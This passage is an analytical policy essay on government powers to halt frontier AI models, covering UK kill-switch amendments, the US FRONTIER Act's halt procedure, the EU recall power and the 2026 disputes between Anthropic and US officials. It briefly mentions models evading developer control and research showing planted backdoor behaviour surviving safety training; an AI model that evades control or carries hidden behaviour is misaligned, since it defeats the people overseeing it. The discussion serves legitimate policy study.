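UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running there. He or she would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Sobel described a broader power to the Commons, saying in Parallel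 Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) that the switch could also be used where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". His amendment, like the American bill, requires something to have gone wrong already, although the catastrophe itself need not have happened yet.

Shutting down a whole data center is a crude remedy, because an order aimed at one model could cut off many unrelated customers. Sobel himself pointed out, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), that almost all digital activity relies on data centers.

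In some ways Sobel's safeguards were stronger than those in the American bill. The Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data center operators would have had to practice for a shutdown. They could have restarted only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another, but the amendment set no time limit on a shutdown.

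The amendment also allowed a challenge in the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the government's requirements and order compensation. But it tied this right to a separate set of enforcement powers, under which officials could close premises or turn off systems if they reasonably believed an operator was breaking the rules on preparing for a shutdown. Oddly, an operator that obeyed the original order would apparently have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, without the special remedy available to an operator suspected of an offense.

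The Commons never voted on the proposal. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), MPs rejected three other amendments on 16 June and then passed the bill. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron brought it back in the House of Lords as an amendment, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows. Their version also covered companies that deploy AI on a large scale and added prison terms of up to two years for failing to meet the requirements. Kidron separately proposed requiring approval from the government's AI Security Institute before certain AI products are released, which could catch some dangerous models before anyone needed to halt them.

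The UK government rejected the kill switch in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is weaker for the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and US officials can order them to stop. But a US order could not stop copies running on computers abroad.

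Ministers then proposed new powers of their own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment tabled on 19 October was meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticized a government clause tabled that month for giving officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such inspections could help with the detection problem Marlin described, but officials would still have to decide which companies to inspect.

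## The case for a narrow power that rules out all others

Supporters of a narrow power expect US officials to keep improvising halts under old laws if Congress does nothing. They want Congress to write one demanding procedure and forbid all other ways of halting AI.

Supporters of a narrow halt power would prohibit officials from using other laws to halt AI, which is their answer to the objection that a halt law would simply add to officials' existing powers. At present, an official who stretches an export law to stop a dangerous model can plausibly say that she had no better option. Once Congress had passed a halt law, she would lose that excuse, and a judge could ask why she had avoided using it. An honest official would also know what evidence to gather before acting, and the developer could show its customers a lawful order when it cut them off.

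A narrow power works only if the ban on using other powers holds. If an official can still choose between a statute with strict conditions and one with loose ones, she will use the strict one when it suits her, and Congress will have added to her powers.

### How officials restrict models now

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company shares sensitive technology with foreigners, including those inside the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency. The Defense Production Act lets him make companies put national-defense contracts first and hand over information about their industry.

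The Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2024 that existing laws might achieve some of the goals of frontier AI oversight, but that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models shows how little procedure these laws can involve. Lawfare explains that Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security, Commerce can send these letters privately and has used them fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China.

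Using one to control access to an AI model was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that it raised legal questions. Lawfare found the legal framework "at least" facially plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more doubtful, partly because Commerce itself has taken the view that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. The withdrawal removed the most obvious occasion for a court to settle the legal questions.

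Officials can also ask a company to limit a release without ordering it to. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic works as an implicit threat behind every such request. The president's order of 2 June, though, stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing.

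The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and harsh critic of President Trump, still accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, with safeguards.

### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

Anthropic complied with the June order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the order did not meet that standard and that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. If the government was right that the models' guardrails were weak, officials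 had reason to act quickly and to be careful about what they put in writing.

A company under an order has an obvious interest in demanding more process, but Anthropic had taken this position before the letter arrived. Two days earlier, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared frontier models to airplanes. It proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside testing found unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could accelerate the other three. It also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The rules would exempt small companies, but they could cover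 a challenger that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research before it had any revenue.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) offered several ways to limit the power without choosing among them:

- The agency would have to sue and ask a court to impose the restriction. In an imminent danger it might act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
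- The agency could not rely on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on listed failures, such as a missing evaluation, or on a formal assessment that the deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.
- The agency would have to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards.

Relying on listed failures would make pretext harder, because an official could not halt a model just by declaring it dangerous. But it would also stop an honest official from acting on a danger that the evaluators had missed. The equal-treatment rule has a smaller drawback. It would require an official to explain why she had halted one company's model for a flaw that its rivals' models shared.

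### Section 8: from notice to final order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Secretary of Commerce more discretion than most of Anthropic's options would. Much of that discretion comes from the section's trigger, an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things: give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

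The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk loosely, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself could be some way off. A Secretary could argue that a model with poor safeguards against bioweapons research presents a risk today, even if nobody has yet tried to use it for that.

The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing a provisional order. If the danger leaves no time, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and can last up to 45 days. The Secretary cannot follow it with another provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

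Every order must identify the models covered, describe the source of the danger and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could remove the danger by making a change, the order must describe that change. The restrictions can be partial. For example, the Secretary could block a model's use for cybersecurity work until the developer added a specified safeguard, but leave hospitals and schools free to use it for everything else. Lieu found that export law lacked this middle option.

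The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules, which use the same test for suspending suppliers, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard is sensible for an emergency measure, but section 8 sets no higher one for a final order.

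Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding that includes the facts and the principal reasons. The hearing must be over, or the developer must have missed the deadline to request one. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, it must apply them and attach the results. Section 8 does not require the department to publish any methods, so it could avoid this duty by not publishing them. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

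Congress would learn of a halt before the public did. The Secretary must send each order, including a provisional one, to four congressional committees within three days, and report to them on the use of the power at least twice a year. But she need not publish provisional orders, only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, so the public might have to rely on the developer or a member of Congress for the reasons behind a provisional order. When she does publish, she may remove trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what she has removed.

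### Ending an order, and breaking one

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, section 8 has a procedure for ending a halt. The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the developer has met the criteria or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days, with written reasons for any refusal. After one refusal, the Secretary may summarily reject further applications that do not rest largely on new facts.

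A developer that meets the order's criteria does not have to wait for the order to expire, which helps protect against a permanent emergency. But the Secretary both writes the criteria and decides whether the developer has met them. If the order requires safeguards that "adequately" prevent misuse, the two sides could argue for months about what counts as adequate. A measurable criterion, such as passing a named test, would give a later judge something definite to check.

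Under the FRONTIER Act, disobeying an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the FRONTIER Act adds criminal penalties of up to $1 million per violation and up to 10 years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs someone else to. Those penalties should deter executives whose company could easily afford the daily fine.

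Because of these penalties, a developer also could not safely ignore an order it believed was unlawful and contest it later. It could not challenge the validity of a final order in a case brought to enforce it. It would have to file its own lawsuit and, except for constitutional claims, would generally have to wait for a final order before suing.

### What the exclusivity clause leaves open

The exclusivity clause distinguishes this bill from one that only creates a fast power with better procedures. It makes section 8 the only way for any federal department or official, "including the President", to limit a developer's work on a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorize such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. Any action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the federal district court in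 Washington, D.C.

Congress tried something similar with wiretaps in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the ordinary wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance inside the country. After September 11, President George W. Bush authorized surveillance outside those laws. His Justice Department later argued that Congress had permitted it by authorizing military force against those responsible for the attacks, although that resolution did not mention wiretaps. In 2008 Congress specified that only an express authorization could permit surveillance outside those laws.

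The FRONTIER Act includes that correction from the start. A president could not easily claim that a vaguely worded emergency law overrides section 8, and one who ignored the clause would be acting against the declared will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. Enforcement should also be easier than it was for wiretaps. The surveillance program ran for four years before the press revealed it, but millions of customers would notice a missing model the same day.

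But the clause applies only to an action taken "in whole or in substantial part" on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so an official can avoid it by giving a different reason. The sponsors seem to have intended this limit, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as covering restrictions on that ground.

If the bill had been law when Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter in June 2026, the letter would have met the part of the clause about effect, because it had the effect of restricting deployment. The dispute would have been about the ground for the restriction. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied on a provision that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The department's lawyers could have argued that the letter was about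 foreigners' access to sensitive technology, so section 8 did not apply.

Anthropic could reasonably have replied that the government was worried about catastrophic cybersecurity incidents, and that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack falls within the bill's definition. If the company could show that this worry was a substantial part of the reason for the letter, a judge could declare the letter unenforceable. But to win, Anthropic would have had to argue that the government sincerely saw its product as an imminent catastrophic risk, while the government's lawyers insisted that officials had only thought it fairly dangerous. Few companies would want to make that argument in public, especially before a stock-market listing.

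The exclusivity clause is even less effective against pretext. If an official wants to punish a company for its politics and cites foreign access, the clause does not apply, because catastrophic risk is neither her stated reason nor her real one. The developer then has to rely on export law or the Constitution. The clause therefore restrains an official who sincerely fears a catastrophe more than one who wants a pretext.

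The clause also gives officials a reason to understate a danger. An official who believes that a model is about to help someone kill thousands of people must use section 8, which requires a hearing and reports to Congress. If she claims only that the model might help a foreign hacker do $200 million of damage, section 8 does not apply, but she can still try an export-control letter. She may then get much the same result with weaker evidence and less scrutiny.

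The AI Kill Switch Act would open another route to a shutdown. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown because an incident had already happened, without claiming that catastrophic risk was imminent. The developer might argue that the order was really based on fear of a worse incident to come, and that the exclusivity clause therefore applied. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8, so the courts would have to resolve the conflict, possibly during an emergency.

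### Ways to close the gap

Congress might solve this by making section 8 the only way to restrict a frontier model because of what it can do or how well its safeguards work, however serious the danger, with an exception for export controls that leave Americans' access intact. The June order would not have qualified for the exception, because Anthropic had to disable the models for all its customers to be sure of complying. Section 8 would also need to provide for lesser dangers, or officials would have no lawful response to them. A clause covering restrictions imposed for any reason would be too broad, because it would stop officials from blocking a sale to a hostile army or enforcing privacy law against a developer.

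The Center for American Progress instead suggests requiring disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". Officials could still choose which statute to use, but they could no longer avoid the safeguards by choosing an old one. This design is probably sturdier, because a judge would only have to decide whether the government had restricted a model, which is much easier than deciding why. But it would be somewhat less clear than a single procedure, and a developer could still face orders from several departments at once.

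Neither approach would do much about requests from officials. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, there was no order for a judge to strike down. The exclusivity clause covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model, and a lawyer might argue that a request counts. But the clause's main remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which is of little use to a company that complied because it feared the consequences of refusing. Requiring officials to report such requests to Congress would help more.

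### The Secretary's hearing officer and adviser

The hearing would be the developer's main chance to contest a provisional order, and the Secretary who issued the order would decide the result. A hearing officer may preside, but the Secretary picks that officer. Section 8 does not require the officer to come from outside the department, nor does it protect the officer from dismissal for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

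US agencies often bring and judge the same case, and courts generally allow it. The arrangement is more worrying here because section 8 keeps most challenges to a provisional order out of court until a final order follows, whereas a company can usually get to court soon after an agency rules. The hearing would still be useful, because the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence and a judge who later reviewed a final order could see how well that evidence had stood up to questioning. Congress could make the hearing more useful by assigning it to an administrative law judge from another agency. This would not delay the halt, because the order would stay in force in the meantime.

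The bill's other internal check is weaker. Before making a finding, the Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints all the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them, while this post rests on a single line in the bill's definitions. Requiring the Under Secretary's agreement would add little if the Secretary could still choose someone sure to agree. Senate confirmation would help, as would sending the Under Secretary's written advice to Congress with the order.

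An earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing center for testing AI. It authorized $100 million a year for three years and special authority to pay technical experts more. The FRONTIER Act gives the new office neither. Even a capable and independent Under Secretary might therefore have to rely on other people's tests, including those from the halted developer's rivals.

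The bill creates one source of advice outside the department. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private evaluator that checks their safety practices. If the evaluator concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But the Secretary could issue an order without such a referral, and the Under Secretary would control the evaluators' licenses. Congress could require the Secretary to ask the evaluator for an opinion before issuing a final order and to explain any disagreement. The Secretary could still act, but one using a pretext would have to answer objections from evaluators who knew the model well.

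### The European Commission's recall power

The European Union has already given a regulator a comparable power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". Under the act's original timetable, the power applies from August 2026. It is formally a power to request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for a single continuing violation.

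American states have been more cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared several state bills with the EU act and found that the most interventionist had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice had become law.

Article 93 gives the Commission wide discretion, with no threshold of deaths or damage for a recall and no date on which a restriction must end. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead of pressing for a withdrawal. This process suits a problem that develops over months better than one that develops over hours. The power also concerns a model's availability on the European market, so the Commission could not use it to stop training in California.

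The EU act has its own exclusivity rule, under which only the Commission, not the 27 national governments, can enforce the obligations on general-purpose models. But a national regulator can still act under another law. In 2023, before the act was adopted, Italy's data protection authority cited privacy law in ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks.

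## Would officials use it against firms they dislike?

No US official has held a standby power to halt AI, so the best evidence is how officials have used other powers against companies they had quarreled with. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could legally do so.

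### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the relationship went well at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

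In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the demand was not aimed at Anthropic alone. By then both sides were arguing in public.

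Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some departments six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. That rule would have barred a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts.

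On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each relying on a different statute. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems over the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage them. Section 4713 of the code on public contracts, which Congress added in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. Anthropic had to challenge the first label in a district court in San Francisco and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

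Several departments, including Treasury and State, moved to drop Claude within days. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and that three nearly signed deals worth over $180 million had collapsed. Its chief financial officer estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. These are the company's own figures, and large losses helped its case. But the government did not dispute that Anthropic would be unable to recover them from the government.

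### The government's case

The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that could restrict its product in wartime. It said it could not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools during a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

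Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave the reasons for the label in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models were easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, which would leave the Pentagon running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In later statements to the court, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

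Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defended the label on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier of critical AI creates too much "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

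No commander wants to phone a supplier for permission during a missile attack, which is a good argument for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could change suppliers and offered to help with the transition.

The claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation was much weaker. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut it. Government lawyers later emphasized a different worry, that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a model before delivering it. That worry is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that planted behavior can survive standard safety training. But any developer could plant such behavior, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than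 any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

### Judge Lin's injunction

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 label while the San Francisco case continued. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She asked why the government had gone so much further than changing suppliers, and found that Anthropic would probably win on three legal grounds:

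- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment forbids.
- It had penalized the company without notice or a chance to respond, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Hegseth's ban and the label violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. They went beyond what section 3252 allowed, the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and its decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it lacked a reasoned explanation supported by the record.

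As part of the third ground, Lin wrote that the record "strongly suggests" that the stated reasons were a pretext. Officials had supplied much of the evidence themselves. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and giving interviews is little sign that a company is preparing for it.

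Hegseth also announced the label on 27 February, although the documents supporting it, which should have come first, all dated from 2 or 3 March. The statute required him to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered, but the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees discussed none. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who had been negotiating with the company.

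Officials had also acted as if they did not believe in the danger. Three days before Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that the military needed Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he did not know. By then, law firms had warned contractors to prepare alternatives to Claude.

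### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the label

Lin's injunction did not cover the section 4713 label. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend that label while the court decided whether it was lawful, but three judges refused on 8 April. SupplyChainBrain reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict.

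The judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and had raised substantial challenges, so they expedited the case. But they found that the company had not shown that the label was chilling its speech during the lawsuit, according to MeriTalk. They ruled that the company should bear the burden of waiting for an answer, without deciding whether the Pentagon's reasons were genuine.

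### Two rulings on the same quarrel

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, after the government submitted its full record. She called the record "slim" because its only rationale was Michael's memo. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin disagreed, partly because the same restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the company. She also pointed out that the government had been discussing with Anthropic since April the use of Mythos, a new model, for cybersecurity and other sensitive work. The government offered no evidence explaining why it would discuss such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

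The government had a reasonable reply about the March email. Its lawyers asked why it was still negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if it had wanted to punish the company for its speech. Lin thought officials had wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and then make a deal quietly. But they may have wanted leverage more than revenge, since Hegseth had offered to withhold the label if Anthropic signed, which looks like a bargaining threat. If he used the label mainly to win better terms, the security reason would still be a pretext, but that would be a different abuse from punishing criticism.

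Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but she rejected its separation-of-powers challenge to the president's directive and cleared some agencies. Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 label by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. The decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. The majority also found no constitutional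 violation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The statutes explain part of the disagreement. Lin had to ask whether Anthropic was an adversary that might commit sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit could uphold the label without finding any hostility. The two courts also seem to have focused on different questions. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Lin asked whether that fear was why officials had acted, which is a separate question because officials with a reasonable fear can still act out of spite.

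Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the argument in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were together enough to justify the label. Every frontier model is somewhat unpredictable, so if a court took the same approach to a halt order, an official would need little more than distrust of the developer, which is hard to tell apart from dislike.

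On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, also objected to the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In San Francisco, both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude from its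 own work, although Lin had struck down the wider bans.

### The orders against law firms

A year before the Anthropic dispute, President Trump issued executive orders against large law firms. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who investigated Trump's ties to Russia, and Susman Godfrey had represented a voting-machine company over false claims about the 2020 election. Trump directed agencies to suspend the firms' security clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and seek to end government contracts with their clients. His stated reasons included national security and racial discrimination in hiring.

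These four firms sued, and between 2 May and 27 June 2025 four different district judges in Washington struck down the orders as unconstitutional. The government appealed. The president had listed many of his grievances in the orders themselves, so the judges did not have to search for a hidden motive.

Another firm, Paul Weiss, settled by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes Trump supported, and he withdrew the order against it within about a week of issuing it. Judge Beryl Howell, who heard the Perkins Coie case, thought this counted against the national security explanation, because a firm that really endangered national security would not have become safe by promising free legal work. Eight more firms made deals without receiving an order. The nine firms together promised about $940 million of free legal work, and no judge examined the threats that led to their deals.

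The law firms had an easier case than Anthropic. The judges in their cases did not have to assess an unfamiliar technology, and the president was not relying on a statute that required courts to defer to a Secretary's judgment about a technical risk. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also partly a real disagreement about how the military should use AI. A challenge to a halt order would probably be more like Anthropic's case, because an official can almost always find a real flaw in a frontier model.

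### What a more careful official would do

If Hegseth had posted nothing and waited three weeks, the under secretary for intelligence could have written the risk assessment, and the letters to Congress could have discussed two milder measures and explained why they would not work. Michael could have stopped negotiating. Lin would still have had Anthropic's account of the February ultimatum, the company's clean record and the suspicious timing. That might have been enough for her to question the label, but she could hardly have written that the record "strongly suggests" a pretext.

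Procedural errors are the easiest for a department to fix, since it has plenty of lawyers who can follow a checklist. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. A careful official could have hurt the company considerably that way and had much less to justify in court.

An official who wants to frighten other companies has to let them know what the target did wrong, and a public post reaches all of them at once. Private warnings would also work, especially in an industry with so few firms, but somebody at one of those firms might keep notes. Some officials also gain politically from a public fight with a technology company. A president who wants voters to see him punishing a "woke" firm will probably keep leaving evidence of his motive.

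When a stated danger is a pretext, the hardest evidence to hide is government conduct that contradicts it, because one official rarely controls the whole government. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, other agencies wanted its new model. A similar contradiction could arise with a halt order if the Secretary declared a model too dangerous to run but other departments asked for exemptions, or if she left a rival's equally flawed model alone. But an official could arrange for agencies to stop using the model too, and could usually find some difference between the two companies' models to justify treating them differently.

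The known cases are a poor guide to how often officials act on pretexts, because courts are most likely to find pretext when officials have made angry public statements, and careful officials may never face a lawsuit. Even with unusually open evidence against the Pentagon, including its officials' own statements, Anthropic did not win its case in the D.C. Circuit, where a broadly worded statute helped the government.

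### How far the cases apply to a halt power

Neither case involved an order to stop a model. Claude kept running, and Anthropic could still sell it to customers with no connection to the government. The Pentagon was also acting as a customer in much of what it did, and the law gives the government a lot of freedom over what it buys. Judges might scrutinize an order more closely if it shut a product down for everyone, but they might also be more reluctant to interfere if the Secretary warned them that thousands of people could die.

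The Pentagon's complaint would not have met the trigger in either of the 2026 House bills, because the Pentagon was worried that Claude would refuse to do things, not that it was about to cause a catastrophe. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a covered incident, and none had occurred. The FRONTIER Act requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which would have looked absurd. To use either power, a hostile official would have had to wait for a real incident or find a different danger. The Commerce Department had a different danger to cite when it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June.

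Halting a popular model would also anger millions of users, including some in the official's own department, whereas excluding a supplier from military contracts annoys a few contractors. That anger might deter a Secretary who only wanted to retaliate against a firm. It would do less to deter a private threat of a halt, and the law firms' settlements suggest that many companies would give in to such a threat.

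Both cases also come from one administration, which has been unusually willing to attack companies by name, so they don't show how often other administrations would do the same. Still, a president and a Secretary were willing to use security powers against companies they were openly angry with, and Congress should expect some future official to try the same with a halt power.

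## Could competitors bring about the halt of a rival?

In June 2026 the US government came closer than ever to issuing a halt order. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both models down for everyone. Officials acted the day after Amazon's chief executive warned them about Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also builds its own AI models.

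### Eighteen days in June

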